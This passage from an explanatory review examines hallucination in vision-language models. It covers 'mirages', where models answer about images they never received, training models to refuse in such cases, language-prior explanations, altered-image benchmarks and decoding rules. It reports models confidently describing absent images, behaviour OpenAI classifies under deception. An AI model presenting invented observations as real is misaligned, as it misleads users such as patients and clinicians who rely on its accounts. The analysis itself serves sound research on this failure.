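Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Many of those could be lucky guesses, since if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models and found that it removed 61 percent of multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would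 have removed 70 percent. B-Clean therefore also removes some questions that do require the image.

It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, because the models got them wrong without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1, when given the images, scored only 15.4 percent on the remaining microscopy questions, less than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures of ability.

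### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages are distinct from hallucinations. In their account, a hallucination adds unsupported details to a real situation, such as an extra object in a picture the user supplied. In a mirage, the model invents the situation too, behaving as if it had received a picture and basing everything else on that. They call this a "false epistemic frame". They note that a mirage need not contain any errors, since a model may name the right disease without seeing the scan.

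Under a broad definition, a hallucination is any stated content that the input does not support, even if it happens to be true, like the caption that correctly places an ordinary beach in Thailand. If a model describes a shadow on the left lung in an X-ray it never received, the description is unsupported even if the patient's X-ray does show one. The point about errors therefore does not separate mirages from hallucinations under this definition.

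The argument about the invented situation is better, but the user's question helps the model invent it. One of the researchers' example questions is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture. If the user supplied an X-ray with no fracture and the model named one, the answer would be a hallucination by the researchers' own definition, even though the question had suggested the fracture. It would be odd for the same answer to stop being a hallucination when the X-ray was missing too.

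Other writers do not consistently distinguish mirages from hallucinations. OpenAI describes its models as "hallucinating" answers about missing images, and classifies the behaviour under deception. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* explains the distinction but later uses "hallucinate" for mirages. Ahmed and colleagues adopt the distinction but extend "mirage" to blank and mismatched images. In those cases the user supplied an image and the model described it wrongly, which is a hallucination by almost any definition.

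It makes more sense to treat a mirage as a type of hallucination with its own remedies. For example, a program can check whether an image file has arrived before it runs the model, but that check wouldn't stop the model from inventing a fridge in a real photograph.

However, a correct answer without an image is not always a mirage. A medical question may describe the patient's symptoms in enough detail to identify the disease. If the model just replies "C", it has made no claim about the scan, and the text may fully support its answer. The mirage score counts such answers along with invented descriptions, so it measures how little the answers depend on the images, not how often the model hallucinates.

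### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. Their first proposition concerns the cost of ignoring the image. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. The proposition compares the lowest average penalty that any model could reach with the lowest that a model could reach without using the image. The difference is

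I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image is known too. Their difference, the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), is how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides.

The best possible model gives each answer its true probability for that question and image, so its average penalty is H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image can at best give each answer its true probability for the question alone, so its lowest possible average penalty is H(A | Q). Subtracting the first penalty from the second proves the result.

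Suppose the question is always "Is there a fridge in this kitchen?", and 90 percent of the kitchens in the training data have one (the numbers are illustrative). A model that recognises fridges perfectly has an average penalty of 0. A model that ignores the pictures does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its average penalty is

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.33.

If 99 percent of the kitchens had a fridge, the average penalty would be only 0.06. The better a model can predict the answers from the questions alone, the less it gains in training by using the image.

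The proposition assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities, and it concerns the average over all possible data, not a particular training run. Ahmed and colleagues say that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, but that this does not mean training will select one. Such a model would still have a higher penalty than one that uses the images whenever they add any information. In the example, its penalty would be 2.3 for every kitchen without a fridge.

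The size of the difference depends on the questions. In the tests with five models, the image raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on a set of expert medical questions but by 77.3 points on scanned documents. The models also declined to answer more often on subjects where the image mattered more, which fits the proposition. But this pattern almost disappeared when multiple-choice questions were compared only with each other, and the same was true for most open-ended questions. The models may simply be more willing to answer when they have a list of options.

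The second proposition concerns what the model does when the image is missing. If every training example has a relevant image, training neither rewards nor discourages a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that usually go with the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv.

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given question q. The integral averages the model's answers over all possible images, weighted by these probabilities.

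Suppose that 80 percent of the pictures paired with "What is this mole?" show melanoma. The model answers "melanoma" with a probability of 0.95 for those pictures and 0.10 for the others. Without a picture, it gives that answer with the average probability, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If nearly all the pictures showed melanoma, the average would be close to 0.95, as if the model had received a typical picture of melanoma. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this explains the diseases in Gemini's diagnoses, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy.

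The averaging is an unproven assumption, and a model could respond to a missing image in other ways. The claim about training also does not hold for every model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on questions about missing images, and a model built on a pretrained language model begins with some response to such questions, even if later training never corrects it.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy based on the two propositions. They first trained the connector to match each question with its correct image. Then they trained a small set of added weights in the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four inputs: the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. The target output was the usual answer for the correct image and a refusal for the other three.

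They applied this method to ten open models and repeated it with different random seeds for three of them, giving 15 trained versions. The test had 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of input. The models produced mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9 to 18.1 percent after. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image that the model had received. In a check against human labels, about 40 percent of the responses it called mirages were not mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

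The table shows the average results for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random seed.

| Image supplied | Response counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different subject area | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same subject area | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

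The method almost eliminated mirages for black images, but it was much less effective when the user supplied an incorrect image of the right kind, such as the wrong chest X-ray. To detect that error, a model has to recognise that the image does not fit the question.

However, the models also refused some questions about correct images. These false refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent across the four runs, and they were most frequent in the runs with the fewest mirages. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9 percent, but it refused 44.3 percent of the questions with correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

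Developers can adjust this balance after training by changing the logit of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, lowering that logit reduced false refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent but increased mirages from 6.0 to 10.3 percent.

Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that most of the benefit comes from including black and wrong images in training, not from teaching the model to refuse in general. Training only on correct images raised the mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding black images reduced the rate to zero for black images but left it above 90 percent for wrong ones. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images, without any black or wrong ones, left the rate at 77.3 percent. These results fit the second proposition's claim that ordinary training does not teach a model what to do without a relevant image. They do not test whether the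 model averages over likely images.

There is less evidence that the first stage of training helps. In one comparison, the mirage rate was 6.1 percent with the second stage alone and 6.0 percent with both stages, and the second stage alone produced fewer false refusals. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a certain training penalty would make ignoring the image a losing strategy, but their first stage uses a different penalty. When they tried the penalty from the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

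The training also made the model less sensitive to the kind of prompt that affected GPT-5.2. Telling the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7 to 89.9 percent. The same instruction raised one trained version's rate only from 13.9 to 15.6 percent.

### Mirages when there is an image

A model that can answer without an image might also ignore an image it has received. The original definition of a mirage excludes this case because an image is present, but *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to answers based on something other than the image provided.

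Such an answer looks the same as any other, so they compared each response with the one the model gave without the image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, without the image, that it could not answer or was uncertain.

These labels are uncertain. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a kitchen has a fridge, both with and without the photograph. It may have ignored the photograph, or it may have used it and seen the fridge it expected. If the photograph shows a fridge, the image supports the answer, so even a correctly labelled mirage of this type need not be a hallucination.

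Ben-Levi and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the labels from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the image and text. They used Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. To keep the classifier from relying on the topic, they trained it on pairs of responses with different labels, where both responses answered reworded versions of the same question about the same image. In one set of tests, its accuracy was 57 to 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses usually did worse, so the activations seem to contain some information about the label that the wording does not.

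Accuracy rose to between 71 and 97 percent when the classifier received the difference between the activations in runs with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing those two runs, which makes the result less impressive. Some of the data sets were also very small, with 18 training examples for Ovis on one medical benchmark.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the text alone, and in others it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there, which they call a spurious image. Their main evidence is that the classifier did best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues and the model would rely more on an imagined scan. But VQA-RAD differs from the other benchmarks in many ways, including its format. Within the other benchmarks, the classifier did no better on questions that a person would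 need the image to answer. Researchers could test the hypothesis by altering the supposed spurious image inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

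## Why the most probable word can name an absent object

A model that receives no image has only the language prior. When the user supplies a photograph, the prior still affects every word. If the photograph shows no fridge, the prior can still make "fridge" the most probable next word, even if the photograph has lowered that word's probability.

### Prior times evidence

Write h for the prompt and the text so far, c for the image, and w for a possible next word, treated as a single token. There are two ways to write the probability that the image is c and the next word is w, and they must be equal:

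p(w | h, c) × p(c | h) = p(w | h) × p(c | w, h)

Dividing by p(c | h) gives Bayes' rule:

p(w | h, c) = p(w | h) × p(c | w, h) / p(c | h)

The first factor on the right, p(w | h), is the language prior. The second, p(c | w, h), is the probability of this image among cases where someone describing an image has written h and writes w next. The denominator is the same for every word, so a word's probability is proportional to its prior times the support it gets from the image.

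Suppose that after "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a" the prior is 0.30 for "fridge" and 0.03 for "toaster", with the other 0.67 spread thinly over many words. These illustrative numbers replace the earlier ones, which allowed only four words. The photograph multiplies the support for "toaster" by six and leaves the support for every other word unchanged.

| Next word | Prior | Support from the image | Product | Probability with the image |
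|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| toaster | 0.03 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| all other words | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The products add up to 1.15, and dividing each by 1.15 gives the last column. "Fridge" is still the most probable single word. Its prior is ten times that of "toaster", so the image would have to support "toaster" more than ten times as strongly as "fridge" to make "toaster" more probable. Evidence against a fridge counts as much as evidence for a toaster. If the image also halved the support for "fridge", the products would be 0.15 for "fridge" and 0.18 for "toaster", making "toaster" more probable.

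A vision-language model does not compute the two factors separately, but anyone can measure how much the image changed a word's probability by dividing the probability with the image by the probability without it. This works for every word, right or wrong, so we have to look at the sizes of the two factors to tell whether the prior caused an error.

### What the probability measures

The 0.26 is the chance that a describer would write "fridge" next. It is not the chance that the kitchen has a fridge. If describers never name absent objects, the two are related by

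p("fridge" comes next) = p(fridge is present) × p("fridge" comes next, if present).

Suppose the information the model gets from a photograph of a kitchen leaves a 40 percent chance that there is a fridge, and describers write "fridge" at this point in 65 percent of the kitchens that have one. The probability of the word "fridge" is then 0.40 × 0.65, or 0.26. Suppose also that a toaster is certain to be there, but describers mention it next with a probability of only 0.16. "Fridge" is then the most probable word, although the fridge is probably absent and the toaster is definitely present. The model's probabilities could be exactly right for the information it has, and greedy decoding would still choose "fridge", which is probably a hallucination.

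This can happen only while the model is uncertain. If the photograph ruled out a fridge and the model detected this, the chance of a fridge would be zero, and so would the product.

In the example, we would expect the model to answer "no" if asked whether there is a fridge, but to write "fridge" in its description. Such contradictions seem to be rare. In the earlier comparison of POPE answers with captions, models almost never mentioned an object after answering "no" about it, so they would probably also have confirmed most of the objects they invented if asked.

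### The explanation in three premises

Favero and colleagues conclude that object hallucinations come from excessive reliance on the language prior, not from a poor understanding of the image. That explanation needs three premises:

1. The text so far makes the absent object a likely next word.
2. The image does too little to change this, either by supporting another word or by counting against the absent object.
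3. The absent object's advantage comes from the text, and not from something in the image that suggests it.

If the first two are true, the formula implies that the most probable word can name an absent object. The third is needed to attribute the error to the language prior in particular.

*HalLoc* (2025), a paper on locating hallucinations within a response, writes similar claims as inequalities. A is the correct answer, A_hal the hallucinated one, Q the question and I the image. A "language prior" error has P(A_hal | Q) > P(A | Q), and a "language-image prior" error has P(A_hal | I, Q) > P(A | I, Q). Both hold in the kitchen example, where the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.03 without the image, and 0.26 and 0.16 with it. The second inequality holds whenever a model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so on its own it describes the error without explaining it. But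 if the second holds and the first does not, the image must have led the model to the wrong answer, as when it mistakes a tall white cupboard for a fridge.

### Whether the text predicts the invented object

Favero and colleagues illustrate the first premise with their fridge example. They attribute the high probability of "fridge" to the prior, and their decoding method, which gives the image more weight, favours "toaster" instead. They also plotted the probability of each word in one caption with and without the image. The two runs differed most at objects and attributes and least at articles and punctuation. This suggests that object names are among the words that depend most on the image, so the prior's influence on them needs more evidence than one example without numbers.

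Rohrbach and colleagues tested the idea on their LSTM captioning models in 2018 by training two more models for comparison. The first predicted which COCO objects were in a picture from the picture alone, using the same visual features as the captioners. The second predicted the next word of a caption from the earlier words alone. A word's image consistency is the probability the first model gives it. Its language consistency is 1/R, where R is the word's rank in the second model's predictions, so the top prediction scores 1 and the third scores 1/3.

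In their example, a captioner writes "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contains no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top three predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". "Fork" therefore has the highest possible language consistency, and nothing in the image model's predictions explains it.

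Rohrbach and colleagues then removed, one by one, parts of a captioner called TopDown. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the captioner | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| No attention to particular regions | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| No information about where things are | 25.7% | 17.8% |
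| One LSTM layer instead of two | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| Image supplied only at the start | 23.6% | 15.8% |

Versions that invented fewer objects tended to make errors like the image model's, while those that invented more tended to make errors like the language model's. As the simplest version trained, its errors also became less like the language model's and more like the image model's.

Another test used an existing split of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions had never appeared together in the training captions. The share of TopDown's captions with an invented object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent, and a simpler captioner's rose from 15.4 to 21.3 percent. The stripped-down versions' errors matched the image model less than before, while their language consistency was similar across versions. If models learn which words go together, new combinations should lead them to invent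 more objects. However, the training and test pictures both changed, so unfamiliar combinations may also have been harder to recognise.

The words before invented objects also suggest that captioners were choosing probable words. "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, "laying" before a bed, and "sitting" or "top" before a dining table, the object nearly all the captioners invented most often. Captioners also tended to invent a laptop when the picture showed a cat, and a chair when it showed a dog.

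For more recent models, *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) measured how often an invented object was the one that appeared most frequently in the training data alongside something the description had already mentioned. The shares were 20 and 16 percent in the two cases it reports. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same share for correctly named objects, since real ovens and fridges also appear together, but they suggest that the single strongest association accounts for only a minority of invented objects.

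### When the picture contradicts the expectation

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of the second premise, because the prior and the image usually lead to the same answer. Several research groups have therefore altered pictures so that the expected answer is wrong. The table gives the main results of three such tests.

| Test | Models | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct on altered pictures | People on altered pictures |
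|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | 5 models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% on average | About 45–96% |
| CounterCount | 16 models, including some from 2026 | 91.6% on average | 49.5% on average | 97.5% |
| MissingBench-Verified | 9 models from 2026 | 94–100% | 40–70% | 98% |

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a test built from pictures such as five-legged dogs, an Adidas-style logo with four stripes, and chessboards with a missing piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini gave the answer that would fit the normal version about 76 percent of the time. They were right about the animals with an extra leg only 2 percent of the time. Some of the tasks are also hard for people, which partly explains the models' low average accuracy.

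*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used easier pictures, mostly with few parts to count. Each of its 554 pairs has a normal picture and one with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly for 96.9 percent of the normal pictures and 47.5 percent of the altered ones. The best result on the altered pictures was 64.6 percent, from the open model Gemma-4-31B.

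In CounterCount, 77 percent of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures were the normal count for that subject. The questions were multiple-choice, which could have drawn models to the familiar number, but the share was still about 74 percent when models had to supply the number themselves. If the models had just been bad at counting, their errors would have been spread more evenly.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for an error that is closer than miscounting to inventing an object. They removed one essential part from an object in a real photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered "not visible" for 70.1 percent of the 452 altered photographs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2 percent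 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 46.9 percent. When wrong, every model answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

Luo and colleagues also tested five of the models with an open-ended question that did not name the part, in case naming it had encouraged the models to confirm it. The ranking was the same. All nine models were wrong about 73 of the altered photographs. A newer benchmark, ContraSense, pairs counter-intuitive images with text, and its paper, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), reports that current models still struggle with them.

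These results strongly support the second premise for pictures that contradict a firm expectation. They do not show how often this happens with ordinary photographs, where the expected answer, such as a handlebar on a bicycle, is nearly always right.

### Whether the expectation comes from language

The third premise has the weakest support. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in each question with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy and the share of normal counts barely changed. "How many legs does this animal have?" does not mention a parrot, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture and then given its usual number of legs. They may have learned that number from text, but the language prior for this question could not have supplied it without the image.

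Vo and colleagues found that the background has a large effect. When they removed it, average accuracy rose from 17.1 to 38.1 percent, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 percent. The share of expected answers fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so the models replaced many of the expected answers with other wrong ones. Adding the subject's name to the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points.

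The POPE results also point to a mixture of influences from text and image. The accuracies and shares of "yes" answers that Favero and colleagues report for LLaVA-7B imply that it accepted about 50 percent of random absent objects, 75 percent of popular ones and 82 percent of adversarial ones. The text alone could explain the difference between random and popular objects, because a model can learn that tables are common without seeing the picture. But POPE chooses adversarial objects to suit each picture, and the question "Is there a fridge in the image?" is the same for a kitchen and a beach. Any extra tendency to accept a fridge in the kitchen must come from the image.

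*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested the influence of the scene more directly. It kept the pictures from 50 POPE questions that four models had answered almost perfectly, but changed the objects in the questions. Half of the new questions were about unexpected objects that were present, and half were about expected objects that were absent. F1 scores fell from 96–100 percent to about 60 percent, even for GPT-5. In other examples, GPT-5 reported a sports ball on a baseball field where there was none and missed a train that was in an office.

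Li and colleagues argue that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the fall because the pictures were identical. But the objects in the questions differed, and an unexpected vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. The 50 questions were also unusually hard, and GPT-5 scored 78.6 percent on the full benchmark of 2,000.

Their explanation divides the image into the region where the object would be, r, and the surroundings, s. In the notation used here, this splits the image's support for a word into two factors:

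p(c | w, h) = p(s | w, h) × p(r | w, s, h)

A kitchen in the background increases the first factor for "fridge", even if the region shows only a wall. The second factor should then be small enough to cancel that increase. If it is not, the image makes "fridge" more probable overall, even though no fridge is there.

How much of a prediction counts as language also changes as the model writes. Before the model writes "kitchen", the association between kitchens and fridges can affect the next word only through the image. Once "kitchen" is in the text, that association is part of the language prior. A test that removes the image after "kitchen" will therefore attribute to language some of what the model originally took from the image.

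This may partly explain why researchers disagree sharply about the cause. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) attributes 80 percent of changes in object hallucination to "visual bias" and only 8.6 percent to the language prior. Its attention maps show that when a model names an absent object, it often attends to regions that look like that object, such as bananas when it writes "apples". The percentages come from a single level of image noise, so they are rough at best, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that language is nearly always responsible.

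Another common argument for the third premise is that models attend less to the image when they name absent objects. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that this difference largely disappears when only the first mention of each object is counted. Descriptions tend to repeat real objects but mention invented ones once, so averaging over all mentions compares mostly first mentions of invented objects with a mix of first and later mentions of real ones. A model can use the image when naming an object that isn't in it.

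### Whether the evidence is simply weak

A different explanation is that the model follows the prior only because it gets too little information from the image. The best support comes from experiments that change the image encoder and keep the text decoder much the same. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* reports captioning tests of this kind from 2022. With an encoder that cut pictures into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, 10.3 percent of the objects mentioned in COCO captions were invented. An encoder of about the same size that used 16-pixel squares reduced this to 8.1 percent, and a much larger one with 14-pixel squares reduced it to 6.4 percent.

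In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead weakened the evidence by adding increasing amounts of noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit. The probability of "black" fell, and "yellow" and "green" became the more probable answers. In a wider test with noisy pictures, models tended to name absent objects that are common in COCO or that often appear with a dining table. Leng and colleagues describe this as noise amplifying the language prior, but in the formula the prior stays the same. The noise makes the image fit every colour about equally well, so the result moves closer to the prior.

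Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object in each of 500 COCO training pictures with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" 49 percent of the time, and a version with a larger language model 51 percent. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which can process pictures at higher resolution, reached 66 percent. The smallest Qwen2-VL model scored 94 percent and the largest 64 percent.

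The researchers conclude that better vision helps more than a larger language model. But the LLaVA models also differ in their training, and a black patch is not ideal evidence that an object is absent, since one on a living-room wall could pass for a television. The same study found signs that the models had learned associations between objects. When a picture contained a remote control, the models' logits were higher for an absent TV or laptop than for other absent objects.

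The formula shows why weak evidence and a strong prior can both be responsible. "Fridge" beats "toaster" when

p(fridge | h) / p(toaster | h) > p(c | toaster, h) / p(c | fridge, h).

The left side measures how strongly the prior favors "fridge", which is 10 in the kitchen example. The right side measures how strongly the image favors "toaster", which is 6. The error would disappear if a sharper encoder raised the 6 to 12, or if a different opening sentence lowered the prior for "fridge" from 0.30 to 0.15, which would reduce the 10 to 5. Removing the error by changing one factor would not show that the other was unimportant.

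Therefore, "the model relies too much on the prior" and "the model responds too little to the image" can describe the same error. Relying on the prior is sensible when a picture is dark or blurred, since most bananas are yellow. It is excessive only if the picture contains enough information to settle the question and the model's probabilities do not reflect it. The people who looked at the altered pictures in CounterCount and MissingBench-Verified were nearly always right, so those pictures did contain enough information. The formula does not distinguish between failing to extract that information and extracting it but giving it too little weight. A later section discusses this distinction.

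Both weak visual evidence and a strong prior are needed to explain the mistakes models make. Weak evidence alone could produce any wrong number of legs, but the usual number is by far the most common error. A strong prior alone would not explain why some alterations cause more errors than others. In CounterCount, models gave the normal count for 64 to 67 percent of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. The encoder can detect an extra tail, whereas a missing leg leaves only grass or floor where the leg should be. Similarly, when a kitchen has no fridge, the only evidence of its absence is the wall and counter that fill the rest of the room.

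## Whether choosing the most probable word is the cause

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so it writes "fridge" whenever the model ranks that word first, even if the kitchen in the image has no fridge. The error could come from the model's probabilities, if a better model would have ranked another word first, or from the rule of always picking the top word. Developers would change the model to fix the probabilities and change a decoding setting to fix the rule.

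### What each rule does with the same probabilities

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which only the rule for choosing words can cause an error. LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a cell phone in a picture that had none. It gave "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word, answers "No" every time, while sampling answers "Yes" in 8.8 percent of runs.

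In the kitchen example from the previous section, the most probable word is wrong. "Fridge" has a probability of 0.26, "toaster" has 0.16, and all other words together have 0.58. Greedy decoding names the absent fridge on every run, and sampling names it on 26 percent of runs. But sampling can also name other absent objects, which account for some of the 0.58. If they accounted for a third of it, sampling would name an absent object on about 45 percent of runs, and not always the same one.

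Sampling therefore adds errors where the right word leads and removes some where the wrong word leads. For yes-or-no questions, the net effect is easy to calculate. Take a set of questions for which the model gives its leading answer a probability m, and let a be the share of them for which that answer is right. Greedy decoding is right with probability a, and sampling with probability a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m). The difference is

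(1 − m) × (2a − 1).

This is positive whenever a is more than one half, so sampling does better than greedy decoding only on questions where the model's most probable answer is usually wrong.

Sampling has many more chances to go wrong in a description. Suppose a description has ten places where the correct word is the most probable, but words for absent objects have a combined probability of 5 percent. About 40 percent of sampled descriptions will then name at least one absent object (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Greedy decoding would name none at these places because it always picks the most probable word.

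### Comparisons on yes-or-no questions

POPE results mostly agree with the formula. Yin and colleagues found that switching LLaVA-1.5-7B from greedy decoding to sampling lowered its accuracy from 87.1 to 83.6 percent on the random questions and from 83.6 to 80.2 percent on the adversarial ones. Qwen-VL lost 0.8 to 1.7 points. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (An, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of sampling on the adversarial questions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6 percent with greedy decoding, 81.8 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and 78.5 percent when sampling from the 50 most probable tokens at the normal temperature. In *TPC* (2025), accuracy fell from 85.5 to 84.4 percent when the top-p threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which allows more of the less probable answers.

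Two other tests found almost no difference between decoding methods. In *OPERA* (2023), four small models' F1 scores for sampling with a top-p of 0.9 were within 0.7 points of their scores for greedy decoding. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the unmodified model scored 190 on a test of object existence whether it used greedy decoding, beam search or sampling.

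That last test restricted sampling heavily, with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.7. If the program applies the temperature first, as is usual, it can pick either "yes" or "no" only when the leading answer's original probability is below about 0.60. This does not explain the result in *OPERA*, which used a looser limit. An and colleagues found a loss of 3.5 points with a top-p of 0.7, so differences in the prompts or in how the programs read the answers may also matter.

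Even with greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 16.4 percent of the adversarial questions wrong in the test by Yin and colleagues. Apart from mistakes in the answer key, these are all cases where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Requiring a probability of, say, 70 percent before answering "yes" would correct some of the errors, but it would also turn some correct "yes" answers into "no".

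The evidence on beam search is contradictory. In *OPERA*, a beam of five raised the F1 scores of all four models, including MiniGPT-4's, which rose from 58.5 to 70.3. In *HALC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that beam search made a later version of MiniGPT-4 less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 61.0 to 58.0 percent on the random questions, from 55.3 to 50.3 on the popular ones and from 54.0 to 52.0 on the adversarial ones. Judging by the percentages, each set probably had only 300 questions, so chance could account for some of the drop. The model also said "yes" to nearly everything with or without beam search.

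Beam search should make no difference to a one-word answer, since the most probable token is also the most probable text. It can change the answer when the model writes a whole sentence. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45, and the most probable ways of finishing the sentence have probabilities of 0.6 after "Yes" and 0.8 after "No". The full sentences then have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.36, so beam search selects "No". The answer therefore depends partly on how probable the rest of the sentence is, which may be why beam search improved results in one test and worsened them in another.

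### Comparisons on descriptions

*OPERA* also compares the rules on detailed descriptions of 500 COCO pictures. The table gives the percentage of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIRi), with limits of 512 and 64 tokens.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling, top-p 0.9 | Beam of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 23.7 / 14.5 | 24.8 / 15.7 | 15.8 / 7.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.9 / 8.2 | 10.7 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.8 |
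| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.7 / 6.2 | 14.2 / 8.5 | 13.9 / 5.9 |
| Shikra | 15.4 / 7.0 | 15.4 / 7.6 | 13.3 / 6.4 |

Sampling was worse than greedy decoding for all four models on short descriptions, and about the same on long ones. Beam search had the lowest score in every row, but only InstructBLIP improved much. With beam search, the share of InstructBLIP's long descriptions with at least one invented object fell only from 58.8 to 55.6 percent, so greedy decoding seems to have added invented objects to descriptions that would have had one anyway. For LLaVA-1.5, that share rose from 45.0 to 48.8 percent with beam search, although its CHAIRi fell.

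In other tests, decoding methods that favor more probable text also produced fewer hallucinations, but the differences were small. Yin and colleagues report a CHAIRi of 7.2 percent for greedy decoding and 7.7 percent for sampling. *MetaToken* (2024) reports fewer hallucinations with beam search than with top-p sampling for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, beam search lowered CHAIRi from 6.8 to 6.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 8.3 to 7.6 percent for mPLUG-Owl2. MiniGPT-4 also improved, but by less than its scores varied between runs.

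Part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. Chen and colleagues checked whether the descriptions mentioned particular objects in the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 45.7 percent of them with greedy decoding and 43.8 percent with beam search, and the figures for mPLUG-Owl2 were 43.9 and 42.2 percent. But MiniGPT-4 mentioned slightly more with beam search.

*Generate, but Verify* (2025) reports that with LLaVA-1.5-7B, existing methods produced more hallucinations at higher temperatures and covered fewer of the objects in the picture, although a higher temperature might be expected to add real objects as well as invented ones. This fits an earlier finding about text without images, from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), that sampling from the full probability distribution risks drawing one of the many improbable tokens about which the model is least reliable.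 One text sampled this way included an apparently new species of bird, the "umidauda".

There is less evidence for recent commercial models. *MI-CXR* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open models on series of chest X-rays, and found no systematic gain from raising the temperature to 0.7. The questions were about changes between scans, so the result is only indirect evidence about invented objects.

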